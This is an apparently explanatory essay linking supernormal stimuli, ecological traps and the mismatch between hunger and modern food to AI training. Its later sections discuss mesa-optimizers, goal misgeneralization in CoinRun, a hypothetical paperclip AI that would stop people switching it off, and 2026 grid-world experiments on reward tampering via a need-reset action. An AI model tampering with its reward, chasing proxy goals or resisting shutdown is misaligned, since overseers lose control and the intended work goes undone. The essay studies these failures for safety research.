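A herring gull has a yellow bill with a red spot near the tip. Hungry chicks peck at the bill, and the parent regurgitates food. In the late 1940s the zoologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues held model heads in front of newly hatched chicks and counted the pecks. The shape and colour of the head made little difference, but chicks pecked more at a bill with a spot than at a plain one. A thin red rod with three white bands near the end, which looks nothing like a gull to a human, received about a quarter more pecks than a realistic plaster head.

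The rod is a supernormal stimulus, an artificial object that triggers an innate response more strongly than the natural object does. Supernormal stimuli are possible because selection acted only on chicks' responses to things they encountered. A chick that pecks more at thinner and redder objects does well among gulls, and selection didn't act against pecking at painted rods because the chick's ancestors never encountered any.

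In Tinbergen's first tests of colour preference, chicks pecked more at a black spot than at a red one. He suspected they had tired of the red-spotted model, which they had seen far more often than the others, so he adjusted the results to allow for this. In 2009 Carel ten Cate and colleagues repeated the tests with a fairer procedure and found that chicks do prefer red.

Chicks soon learn to peck more selectively. In the 1960s Jack Hailman found that after several days of feeding from their parents, laughing gull chicks pecked mainly at models that resembled the parents. So the innate bias only has to get the chick its first few meals.

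Some animals do not correct the error. In Western Australia in the early 1980s, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were large, brown and shiny like the females, and had rows of small bumps that reflected light much as a female's wing covers do. Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground, and two attracted males within half an hour. The beetles stayed until someone pulled them off, and ants attacked one male as it clung to the glass. Gwynne and Rentz did not measure how many real matings the bottles prevented.

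An ecological trap is a habitat that animals prefer even though they do worse in it than in another available habitat. In 2007, Bruce Robertson and Richard Hutto reported such a trap in Montana for the olive-sided flycatcher, a bird that nests in forests opened up by fire. Selective logging also leaves an open forest with scattered trees. The birds preferred logged forest to burned forest, but their nests succeeded only about half as often there, probably because logged forest had more nest predators.

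To show that a habitat is a trap, researchers have to measure both what the animals prefer and how well they breed. Robertson and Hutto reviewed earlier claims in 2006 and found few studies that did both, so it is unclear how common traps are. Biologists are also more likely to write about biases that fail, such as a beetle's attraction to beer bottles, than about the many that still work.

### Hunger where food is plentiful

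Sutskever told Patel that people's fairly simple emotions still serve them well in a world very unlike the one where those emotions evolved. He gave hunger as a possible exception, saying that it fails to guide people correctly now that food is abundant, though he wasn't sure it counts as an emotion.

Much else has changed along with the food supply, so rising obesity alone does not show that he is right. *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that changed only the food. Twenty adults lived on a hospital ward for four weeks. They received two weeks of ultra-processed food, which manufacturers make mostly from refined ingredients and additives, and two weeks of unprocessed food, in random order. The researchers offered each person about twice as much food as they needed and told them to eat as much or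 as little as they liked. The meals offered on the two diets contained similar amounts of energy, sugar, fat, fibre and salt.

People ate 508 more kilocalories a day on the ultra-processed diet. The table combines results from the original paper with a later analysis of the same data, *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, 2025).

| | Ultra-processed diet | Unprocessed diet |
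|---|---|---|
| Energy eaten in an average meal, without drinks | 830 kcal | 719 kcal |
| Weight of food eaten in an average meal, without drinks | 424 g | 666 g |
| Sugar eaten per day | 93 g | 97 g |
| Change in body weight over two weeks | +0.9 kg | −0.9 kg |

The trial gives little support to a simple account of mismatch, in which people overeat modern food because it is sweeter and tastier than anything our ancestors ate. People ate about the same amount of sugar on both diets, rated the meals as similarly pleasant and reported similar hunger and fullness. But ratings from twenty people on a few menus cannot show whether ultra-processed food tastes better in general. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* notes that researchers can only collect such ratings for a limited set of products.

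Eating speed is a more promising explanation. On the ultra-processed diet, people ate 17 more kilocalories per minute, perhaps because the food was softer. The solid food also had about 85% more energy per gram. The researchers had matched the meals overall only by dissolving extra fibre in the drinks, which do little to make people feel full. Signals from the gut arrive late, so someone who eats soft, energy-dense food quickly can swallow a lot before they take effect. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (Forde, Heuven and colleagues, 2025) compared two ultra-processed diets whose different textures led people to eat one faster than the other. The effect of eating rate on energy intake lasted throughout the two weeks of each diet.

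Hall and colleagues also considered whether people were eating to reach a protein target. Participants ate almost exactly the same amount of protein on both diets, although the ultra-processed food contained slightly less of it. They might have kept eating until they had enough protein, and so taken in extra fat and carbohydrate. The researchers calculated that this could explain at most half of the difference in calorie intake.

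Brunstrom and colleagues looked at which parts of each meal people chose. They measured how evenly a food's energy was split between carbohydrate and fat with the index

1 − |2x − 1|,

where x is the share of that energy that comes from carbohydrate. The index is 1 for an even split and 0 if all of the energy comes from one of the two. Earlier experiments had found that people value foods with an even split more than foods with the same energy from mainly one source. At lunch and dinner, the ultra-processed foods that people ate averaged about 0.65 and the unprocessed foods about 0.42. Few wild foods combine the two evenly, so a croissant may be closer to a supernormal stimulus than a spoonful of sugar is.

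On the unprocessed diet, people filled up on fruit and vegetables, even though the same meals also included richer foods. Brunstrom and colleagues suggest that people were also seeking vitamins and minerals, a form of "nutritional intelligence". They did the analysis after the trial, and people might just have liked the fruit. But if they are right, the same appetite that led people to overeat on one diet guided them quite well on the other.

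Sugar can mislead the appetite when people drink it. In 2000 Doreen DiMeglio and Richard Mattes gave 15 adults 450 kilocalories of sugar a day for four weeks as jelly beans, and for another four weeks as a soft drink. People ate correspondingly less of other food during the jelly bean weeks but not during the soft drink weeks, when they gained weight. Sweetness accurately signaled energy in both cases. The failure came later, when appetite seems to have barely adjusted for the energy people drank. Before people kept animals for milk or learned to press fruit, they would rarely have got much energy from drinks after infancy.

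### Does the effect last?

Longer trials have found smaller effects. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, 55 overweight or obese adults in England were given each kind of food for eight weeks, and both menus followed official advice on healthy eating. People lost 2.06% of their body weight on minimally processed food and 1.05% on ultra-processed food. Since they lost weight on both, the category of food matters less than which foods are on the menu.

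Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, argue that the trials do not establish that processed food causes obesity. They note that in the English trial the diets differed only in the first eight-week period, and that ten people dropped out while eating minimally processed food but none while eating ultra-processed food. In a 2025 trial with 43 men, weight fell on unprocessed food and stayed the same on ultra-processed food, but energy intake did not differ significantly. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, another 2026 review, interprets much the same evidence as pointing consistently towards higher intake and weight, but acknowledges that the trials are small and short.

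Rutigliani and colleagues also think the effect in Hall's trial was temporary. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by an average of 25.5 kilocalories each day, and they calculate that the difference between the diets would have disappeared within another two weeks. But intake on the unprocessed diet also fell, by about 8 kilocalories each day, although that could be chance. The gap was still 459 kilocalories in the second week of each diet. If both trends had continued, it would have taken about three weeks to close, but two weeks of data are a poor basis for predicting the following month.

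The trials support a narrower claim than Sutskever's, that hunger guides people less well when food is soft, dense or liquid, at least for a few weeks. No one has shown in an experiment that this accounts for obesity, which usually develops over years. A follow-up trial by the US National Institutes of Health should help identify the cause. According to NIDDK's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*, the trial enrolled 66 people and finished in August 2025. It compared an unprocessed diet with three ultra-processed ones, which differed in energy density and in how many of their foods were extremely palatable.

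### Why some people store so much fat

To call a bias a mismatch is also to claim that it was once an advantage. In what became known as the thrifty gene hypothesis, for example, the geneticist James Neel proposed in 1962 that famines had favoured people whose bodies stored fat efficiently, and that the same genes now cause diabetes because the famines no longer come.

*Obesity*, which John Speakman co-wrote, says there is almost no support for the attractive idea that famines selected for people who store fat easily. Hunter-gatherers have a more secure food supply than subsistence farmers, so regular famine probably began with agriculture, about 10,000 years ago. If a catastrophic famine has come about every 150 years since then, selection has had fewer than seventy opportunities to act. Famines also kill mainly small children and people over forty. Fatness is unlikely to determine which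 small children survive, and most people over forty have already had their children.

The amounts of fat do not fit either. Among Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men carry enough fat to survive about three weeks without food, and women about six. Some very obese patients have fasted under medical supervision for more than a year. No known famine or illness would have required reserves that large.

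Speakman's alternative replaces a single set point for body fat with two limits. The body resists losing fat below the lower limit and gaining it above the upper one, and does little in between. This fits the finding that Americans gain an average of 0.3 to 0.5 kilograms over the winter holidays and do not lose it afterwards. Illness and reproduction could have maintained the lower limit, since fat helps people through both. Predators could have maintained the upper one, since a heavy animal escapes less easily and has to spend more time feeding. Once our ancestors had little to fear from predators, mutations that raised the upper limit did no harm and spread by chance. People who inherited a high limit now gain weight until they reach it.

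In *Integrating the Thrifty Genotype and Evolutionary Mismatch Hypotheses*, Brassington, Arner and colleagues (2024) reject the emphasis on famine but keep much of Neel's idea. Humans have large brains, long lives and frequent births, all of which take a lot of energy, and they store more fat than other primates, so Brassington and colleagues consider everyone somewhat thrifty. They say researchers have not properly tested the drift account, which lacks good support. In *Fatness and fitness*, Higginson, McNamara and Houston (2016) offer another possibility, using a mathematical model of an animal that must avoid both starvation and predators. In the model, excess fat usually does so little harm that selection against it is weak. The immediate rewards of eating could then override the animal's controls without any drift.

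| Explanation | Effect of selection in the past | Reason for weight gain now |
|---|---|---|
| Thrifty genes | Famine favoured people who stored more fat | The famines no longer come |
| Costly human bodies | Limited food favoured fat reserves in everyone | Energy is always available |
| Drift | Selection stopped removing genes for fatness once predators were rare | Some people have a high upper limit |
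| Weak selection | Excess fat carried only a small penalty | The rewards of eating override weak controls |

Genetic evidence has not settled whether fat storage was an advantage. If it was, genes that promote it should show signs of past selection. *The Impact of Early Human Migration on Brown Adipose Tissue Evolution* describes work from Speakman's group on nine gene variants that affect body mass and show such signs, but in five of them selection had favoured leanness. Brassington and colleagues cite a variant of the gene CREBRF that is common in Samoa, raises body mass and seems to have been under selection. But according to *Obesity*, later work suggests that this variant adds lean tissue instead of fat, and it could have become common because a few of the islands' first settlers happened to carry it.

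A stricter test would be to look for a gene variant that helps people who live much as our ancestors did and harms people in industrial societies. Brassington and colleagues know of no systematic search for one. They mention APOE4, which raises the risk of heart disease in industrial countries. Among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in Bolivia, it reduces inflammation and does not seem to raise that risk.

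The environmental half of the mismatch account has stronger support. Obesity and heart disease are rare among the Tsimane and the Hadza, and human genes have hardly changed since the 1950s, so new surroundings must explain most of the recent rise. It remains uncertain whether selection tuned hunger for scarcity or left its upper limit untested. A designer who copied hunger would have to guard against both problems by adjusting the drive to the machine's actual energy supply and adding a firm upper limit.

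### When a fixed bias beats learning

A bias that sometimes fails may still be better than the alternative. An animal without it has to learn, which takes time and can also end in the wrong choice. Suppose that learning leads to the right choice 95% of the time and costs 0.15 of the prize. On average the learner gets

0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80

of the prize. An animal with a fixed preference pays nothing to learn, so it does better if its preference is right in more than 80% of generations. If learning were free, the preference would have to be right more than 95% of the time. If learning cost 0.40 of the prize, as it might for a young animal surrounded by predators, 55% would be enough.

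These thresholds are too generous to the fixed preference if a whole population shares it, because one bad generation leaves fewer parents for all the generations that follow. Suppose that the right choice gives an animal 1.5 surviving offspring on average and the wrong choice gives it 0.5, so that the prize is worth one offspring. A population of learners multiplies by 0.5 + 0.80 = 1.3 every generation. A population with a fixed preference that is right in a fraction R of generations multiplies on average by

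1.5ᴿ × 0.5¹⁻ᴿ,

which exceeds 1.3 only when R is above about 87%. Rare disasters count for more than a simple average suggests.

In a fruit fly experiment published in 2009, Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens varied how often the best place to lay eggs stayed the same from one generation to the next, and how reliably a fly's own experience showed where that place was. Over 30 generations, some kinds of change favoured learning and others selected against it. Even in a changing world, learning is worthwhile only if the animal's experience is a good guide to what it should do next.

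In a later experiment, published in 2014 and discussed by Heyes and colleagues, Dunlap and Stephens studied prepared learning in flies. Before choosing where to lay their eggs, the flies encountered bitter quinine together with a colour and an odour. Dunlap and Stephens controlled how well each pairing predicted where eggs would survive. After 40 generations, flies from populations in which odour had been reliable and colour unreliable were better at learning to link quinine with odour and worse at learning to link it with colour. If colour then became the reliable cue, these flies would be at a disadvantage, even though they could still learn.

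Other animals also seem to have biases suited to their way of life. Versace and Vallortigara mention birds that learn more readily to move on after finding food than to return to the same spot. This makes sense for a bird that feeds on nectar, since it has just emptied the flower, but the same bias would be a handicap at a garden feeder that never runs out.

Biologists have found that both the ability to learn and its use have drawbacks for flies. In 2003 Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki reported that larvae from flies bred for better learning competed less well when food was scarce. They later found that flies that had to keep learning laid fewer eggs. In 2008 Joep Burger and colleagues reported that flies bred for better learning had lives about 15% shorter than other flies, and that flies bred for long life were worse at learning.

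Costs like these could explain why animals do not already learn as well as they might. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection* describes an experiment in which researchers bred wasps for their memory of a colour they had seen while laying eggs. The wasps' learning improved markedly within ten generations. The ancestral wasps must therefore have had the genetic variation for better learning, but something had kept natural selection from acting on it.

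The losses measured in flies that learn, such as laying fewer eggs, do not apply to machines. The calculation above still does, because most AI models stop learning when they go into use. It implies that a frozen model is better than one that keeps learning when conditions are stable and mistakes made while learning do serious harm. Dupoux and colleagues argue that freezing a model exposes it to domain mismatch, in which real life differs from the training data. They do not think more training data would remove the problem, because the world keeps changing and always contains cases that nobody collected. They propose letting machines keep learning, as animals do.

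### From fitness to proxies

Some AI researchers draw a more worrying lesson from evolution. Selection favoured fitness, but it produced animals that pursue sweetness, warmth and sex. Humans are the only animals that understand what fitness is, yet many use contraception. Training an AI system on a reward might likewise produce one that pursues something else.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument about trained systems that search for ways to achieve a goal of their own. The paper calls such a system a mesa-optimizer and distinguishes the system's goal from the base objective, the score that training improves. Training selects a system for how well it behaves on the training tasks. Two systems with different goals can behave equally well on those tasks, so the score alone isn't enough to distinguish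 them.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training may find a proxy for the intended goal first, because a proxy is often simpler to represent and quicker to act on. A person who cared only about fitness would have to work out how a stubbed toe might affect their number of descendants, whereas pain makes them more careful at once. Hubinger and colleagues also imagine a cleaning robot whose goal is to collect as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. It would clean well until it found a potted plant, and then it would collect the soil too.

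Quintin Pope, who also researches AI alignment, thinks evolution differs too much from AI training to support such predictions. He argued this in two 2023 essays, a reply to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new areas but its good behaviour does not.

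Pope points out that evolution shaped people's brains indirectly, by setting a starting point and some reward circuits, and each brain then learned from its own experience. AI training adjusts the network's connections directly, so it is more like learning within one lifetime than like evolution. He also rejects the idea that evolution trained humans in one environment and released them into another. People who love ice cream have eaten it, and their reward circuits reinforced the habit. An ancient human with the same circuits but no ice cream would not have wanted it. Pope sees the ancient and modern humans as two training runs with different data, and concludes that designers should avoid rewarding an AI for things it should not do.

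Pope's reply works well for tastes that people learn, and the experiments on hunger fit it. Mice respond much more strongly to chocolate pellets after they have eaten them, and rats come to like a flavour that precedes nutrients in the gut. A designer who rewarded a machine for sweetness would be choosing the proxy, so if the machine sought sweet things that did it no good, it would be doing what the designer had rewarded.

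His reply works less well for the beetles. No beetle had received a reward for mating with glass. Selection shaped the response directly, in a world without bottles, and the response failed as soon as bottles appeared. A model that has stopped learning is in a similar position when it is given an input absent from its training.

Evolution also faced a constraint that AI designers may not. If Turner is right that the genome cannot locate learned concepts, evolution could not have attached a reward to the idea of fitness, which no ancestor had anyway. A language model, by contrast, has probably learned a good deal about what people want from it before its designers begin to reward its behaviour. Designers can also test a system in unusual situations and retrain it. This doesn't guarantee that the system will adopt the intended goal, but it makes the human failure to pursue fitness a poor basis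 for estimating how often AI training will go wrong.

The comparison is closest for the outer loop that Dupoux and colleagues propose. Its score would serve as fitness, and the learners would pursue whatever rewards the search had found, as Muszyński's Pong players did.

Experiments on machines are better evidence about ordinary training than any analogy. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end. It had learned a proxy for the reward, much as a gull chick responds to a thin, red shape rather than to its parent.

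The agent did not need to be a mesa-optimizer to make this mistake, since a simple habit of running right would be enough. The experiment therefore confirms that training on a reward can leave a system following a proxy, but not that such a system will plan towards a goal of its own. Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Designers can add such variation in advance, whereas evolution could not expose beetles to bottles before they existed, but designers must first realise that the position of the coin might matter.

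## What happens when a machine is given a hunger-like drive

Food becomes less rewarding as an animal fills up, whereas a fixed reward for sugar stays the same however much an animal or machine has already eaten. A designer could copy hunger by giving a machine a drive that rewards it for getting energy, or anything else it needs, only until it has enough. Researchers have worked out the mathematics of such drives and built machines that use them successfully. But two experiments from late 2026 suggest that a machine with a drive can learn worse than one without it if there is an easy way to switch the need off.

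### A reward that depends on need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's internal state as a list H of quantities that its body regulates, such as glucose and temperature. Each quantity hᵢ has a set point hᵢ*. The drive is the distance of the whole state from its set points:

D(H) = (Σ|hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

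where n and m control how steeply the drive rises. The homeostatic reward for an outcome is the fall in drive that it causes:

r = D(before) − D(after).

Suppose a machine has one need, energy, with a set point of 10, and that n = 2 and m = 1, which makes the drive D the squared distance from the set point. At an energy of 6, the drive is 4² = 16. Eating 3 units of sugar raises the energy to 9 and lowers the drive to 1, so the reward is 15. Eating 3 more raises the energy to 12 and the drive to 4, so the reward is −3. A machine with a fixed reward of 5 per unit of sugar would earn 15 for every 3-unit meal, however much it had already eaten.

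Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises its discounted total of homeostatic rewards also minimises its discounted total distance from the set point. The reason becomes clear if we add up the rewards. Let D₀ be the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on the drive at later steps. The total is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent cannot change D₀, so it can raise the total only by keeping the later drives low.

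The proof requires the discount factor γ to be less than one. Without discounting, the intermediate drives cancel and only the first and last matter. An agent that starts at an energy of 6 and ends at 10 would receive a total reward of 16 whether it ate at once or nearly starved first. With γ = 0.9, it would still receive 16 for eating at once, but only 5.6 if it stayed at 6 for ten steps before eating. Keramati and Gutkin suggest this is why animals value early rewards more than late ones.

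An agent with a homeostatic reward can also learn to act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin modelled, animals received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent learned the same response because warming early kept its temperature closer to the set point. A rule that reacts only to the current temperature could not produce this response.

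The reward depends on how well the agent judges its internal state. Digestion is slow, so Keramati and Gutkin assume that animals use taste to estimate how much a food will reduce the drive. They suggest that mistaken estimates may contribute to overeating very palatable food. A machine at an energy of 6 would estimate a reward of 15 for a sweetener that tasted like 3 units of sugar, although the machine's energy would not change. A homeostatic reward therefore still relies on a proxy, the sensor's estimate of the machine's state.

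### Machines that regulate themselves

In a review that covers several of their own experiments, Yoshida and colleagues describe agents that learned to move a whole simulated body because they had to reach food to satisfy their needs. These agents received no reward for the movement itself. Other agents learned from camera-like images, and one experiment used a real robot.

Separate drives can also help an agent explore. The review describes work by Zack Dulberg and colleagues, who gave each need its own learner and let the learners compete to choose the next action. This worked better in complex, changing environments than one learner with a single combined reward. The result also fits Hamidi and Deacon's suggestion that designers should keep some objectives separate.

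Researchers have begun to extend drives to social behaviour. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) links the internal states of agents, so that one agent's need can affect another's drive. Yoshida and colleagues think such links may lead agents to help each other.

Most reinforcement learning methods estimate an agent's average total reward, but an average can hide large deviations above and below a set point. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses a method that tracks the full range of possible totals. The method can solve a version of Keramati and Gutkin's problem when the task has a fixed length, but tasks with no fixed end require stricter conditions. One is that the penalty must be proportional to the distance from the set point and not, for instance, to its square.

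These results show that homeostatic rewards can produce useful behaviour. In the approach Yoshida and colleagues describe, an agent restores its internal state by obtaining resources from its surroundings, but a machine might be able to change that state directly.

### Why a limited goal might be safer

AI safety researchers are interested in drives because a goal with no limit can lead to extreme behaviour. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) discusses an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it would make fewer paper clips if they did.

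Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö have designed simple test worlds for agents with bounded goals, for which more is not always better. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) argues that such goals reduce the incentive for extreme actions. If an AI had a set point of 100 paper clips, taking over a second factory would not increase its reward, and making extra clips would lower it.

A homeostatic reward can also make an agent more cautious. In the energy example, a machine at energy level 6 gets a reward of 12 for eating a guaranteed 2 units. If it instead takes an equal chance of 4 units or none, its reward is 16 or 0, which averages 8. With a fixed reward per unit, both choices would have the same average reward.

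A hunger-like drive might also help a machine balance its goals. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* notes that designers usually combine goals by giving each a weight and adding them up, and that AI systems balance several goals much less well than animals do. With squared drives, the most neglected need becomes the most rewarding to satisfy. If one need is 4 units below its set point and another is 1 unit below, gaining one unit of the first reduces the drive by 7, while gaining one unit of the second reduces it by 1. With fixed weights, a machine might keep collecting whichever was easier to get.

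A set point can still leave reasons for extreme behaviour. A machine with a drive to have exactly 100 paper clips might go to great lengths to guard or recount them. It might also find a way to make itself register 100 clips without producing any.

### An agent that can reset its own needs

Reward tampering, or wireheading, means changing one's own reward signal, or the internal state it depends on, instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage. In a November 2026 preprint, Metoyer tested the idea that a bounded reward might be safe from tampering because it limits how much there is to gain.

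The agents acted in two small grid worlds. In DoorKey, an agent had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it had 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The agent saw only a 7-by-7 patch of the grid. Success earned a reward of up to 1, with more for finishing sooner.

Metoyer also gave the agents three needs: to see new views, pick up objects and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew a little at every step, up to a maximum of 1, and the matching action reduced it. The set point was zero and the drive was the sum of the squared needs, so the drive started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Metoyer added the homeostatic reward to the task reward.

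In some runs, an action that normally did nothing reset all three needs to zero, and the agent received the whole fall in drive as a reward. The agents learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. The table shows in how many runs the agent learned to solve the task reliably. At a growth rate of 1/160, a need would take 160 steps to grow from zero to its maximum. Normalisation is a common setting that rescales the learning signals within each batch of experience.

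| Task | Growth of each need per step | Normalisation | Solved with reset action | Solved without reset action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and in 71 of 80 without it. Metoyer also trained agents with no needs, which solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs with normalisation on. Slowly growing needs therefore helped when the agent had to satisfy them in the intended way (20 of 20 runs), but with the reset action, agents with these needs did worse than agents with none (1 of 20).

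A modest penalty for each reset solved the problem. Metoyer tested three penalties in DoorKey with slowly growing needs and normalisation on. Agents solved the task in 3 of 20 runs with a penalty of 0.01, and in all 20 with a penalty of 0.1 or 1. With the 0.1 penalty, agents in seven runs still reset at least once per episode on average, and learning was slower than when agents had no reset action. Metoyer had predicted that this penalty would be too small and that only about three runs would succeed.

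Such a small penalty was probably enough because the needs grow back slowly after a reset. The first reset earns a reward of 0.75, but another reset seven steps later reduces the drive by only 3 × (7/160)², or about 0.006. If the agent satisfies no needs in the meantime, it has to wait about nine steps for a reset to offset a penalty of 0.01, and about 29 steps for a penalty of 0.1. Frequent resets therefore lose reward at the higher penalty.

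### Why the learner failed

In Metoyer's experiment, cheating earned the agent less than doing the task, whereas in much of the earlier work on reward tampering it earned more. Without discounting, the total homeostatic reward is the starting drive, D₀, minus the final drive, because the drives in between cancel. The total cannot exceed 0.75 however often the agent resets its needs, with or without discounting.

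An agent can collect this reward and still do the task. If it resets its needs on the first step and then takes the shortest route to the goal, typically 17 steps in DoorKey, it earns 0.75 for the reset and about 0.97 for the task. When the needs grow slowly, they subtract at most 0.03 along the way, so its total is about 1.69. An agent that never finishes can earn at most 0.75.

Metoyer checked 200 versions of each grid, and in every one an agent could earn more by solving the task than by giving up. In DoorKey with the reset action, the best solutions found were worth at least 1.46 after discounting, while the trained agents earned only about 0.7. The best strategy was to reset once or twice and then solve the task. In a simplified grid, the reset action raised the best possible total by only 0.012 when needs grew slowly, because picking up the key and opening the door already satisfied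 two of the needs.

The trained agents acted almost at random rather than tampering single-mindedly. With slowly growing needs, they used the reset on 6% to 10% of steps, less than the 14% expected if they chose evenly among the seven actions. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. Metoyer cautiously concludes that PPO failed to learn the task.

A possible explanation is that an almost random agent already resets its needs often enough to keep them low. The trained agents collected at least 93% of the maximum homeostatic reward, so they had little more of it to gain. Without the reset action, an agent has to pick up the key and open the door to satisfy all its needs, and both steps bring it closer to the goal. The reward for the task is rare at first. In 79 of the 80 runs with the reset action, the agent reached the goal at least once, usually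 early in training, but it rarely learned to repeat this. Metoyer offers a similar explanation and stresses that it is untested.

This makes the result a failure of the learner, since a perfect maximiser of the same reward would have solved the task. A better learning algorithm might therefore have been enough, although penalising the reset was simpler. When the best strategy under a reward is to cheat, by contrast, a more capable agent will probably cheat more, so the designer has to change the reward.

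Agents could develop bad habits even without the reset action. When needs grew quickly in DoorKey, some agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again. With normalisation on, this happened in none of 20 runs at a growth rate of 1/160, but in 9 of 20 at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. The habit earned a negative total reward because the other two needs stayed close to their maximum. It disappeared when Metoyer turned normalisation off, and it did not last in KeyCorridor.

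Letting the needs grow back, the most hunger-like part of the design, did not seem to speed up learning. Agents whose needs never grew back first solved DoorKey after a median of about 283,000 steps, compared with 312,000 for agents whose needs grew slowly. Most of the benefit apparently came from rewards for handling keys and doors, which Metoyer had chosen because those actions were steps towards the goal. The need for new views helped less on its own than an ordinary novelty bonus.

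The experiment covers two toy worlds and one learning algorithm with nearly fixed settings. The reset action was always available, whereas a real system might make its reward signal harder to reach. Metoyer checked the best strategies after the experiments and assumed an agent that could see the whole grid. The preprint reports its failed predictions, which include 9 of its 23 hypotheses, and makes no claim about evolved rewards.

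The experiment also tests only part of the argument for bounded goals. Metoyer concludes that a learner can still abandon a task when a limit on the reward has removed its incentive to do so. But the agents did nothing extreme, so the experiment could not show whether bounded goals reduce extreme behaviour.

### Drives found by search

Metoyer had designed these needs by hand. Under the optimal reward framework described earlier, a search might find better ones. Metoyer (2026) ran such a search in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, then tested whether the resulting drive was useful in a new task and whether it resisted the reset action.

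Each candidate drive had four needs, tied to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and changing the state of a door or box. Three numbers described each need:

- its weight in the drive, which could be negative
- how much one event relieved it
- how fast it grew back, if at all

Each candidate drive was a list of twelve numbers. Its fitness was the agents' average success rate over all of training, so drives that helped agents learn quickly scored higher. Metoyer trained three agents per candidate on each of two tasks, DoorKey and UnlockPickup. In UnlockPickup, the agent must unlock a door and pick up a box behind it.

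Metoyer compared CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm, with random search. CMA-ES tested 12 generations of ten candidates, moving each new generation towards the best earlier candidates. Random search tested 120 candidates drawn without this guidance. Metoyer then retested the best three candidates from each search with ten new agents per task and kept one winner from each search.

CMA-ES seemed better than random search at first, with a top score of 0.71 against 0.61. But in the retest, all three CMA-ES finalists did worse and all three from random search did better, leaving the winners at 0.60 for CMA-ES and 0.63 for random search. With only three agents per task, some candidates had probably scored well by luck, though differences between the sets of random starting values may also have contributed.

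The winners were then tested with 20 new agents per task. The tasks included a harder version of KeyCorridor that was not used in the search. The table shows the average success rate during training and, in brackets, the number of runs that learned to solve the task reliably.

| Reward added to the task reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | Harder KeyCorridor (not in search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 (8) | 0.00 (0) | 0.00 (0) |
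| Bonus for novelty | 0.60 (17) | 0.01 (0) | 0.06 (0) |
| Winner from random search | 0.87 (20) | 0.29 (3) | 0.30 (0) |
| Winner from CMA-ES | 0.84 (20) | 0.35 (8) | 0.46 (4) |
| Needs designed by hand | 0.90 (20) | 0.07 (1) | 0.77 (20) |

The winning drive from CMA-ES was also useful on a new task, where it clearly beat the novelty bonus and the winning drive from random search. The two winning drives did not differ reliably on the two original tasks. The final test used only one drive from each search, so it does not show that one search method is better than the other.

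Random search may have done well because only a few choices mattered. Drives tended to score higher if they rewarded picking things up and changing doors or boxes, and if neither need grew back. If a random candidate has an even chance of getting each of these four choices right, one in 16 will get them all right, or about seven in 120. Metoyer made this rough calculation after the fact, but it suggests the search problem was fairly easy.

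The hand-designed needs did much better in the new task at least partly because Metoyer had specified which events they responded to. In KeyCorridor, these were only picking up a key and opening the locked door. The CMA-ES winner rewarded the first change to any door, and the harder KeyCorridor has several, so an agent could use up that reward on an ordinary door and have no further encouragement to open the locked one. Metoyer has not tested this explanation, and the hand-designed need to open the door also kept growing, which could have helped.

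The CMA-ES winner was not much like hunger, which has to return because an animal must keep eating to survive. The winner rewarded only the first pickup, the first drop and the first change to a door or box in each episode. Only the need for new views grew back. This fits the earlier finding that growing needs did not speed up learning, at least in short tasks that an agent has to complete only once.

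Metoyer finally gave new agents the CMA-ES winner together with a free reset action, which had not existed during the search. The weights of the four needs were 0.55, 0.63, 0.97 and 0.41, and each need started at 0.5. Resetting them all at once would therefore earn

0.5² × (0.55 + 0.63 + 0.97 + 0.41) = 0.64.

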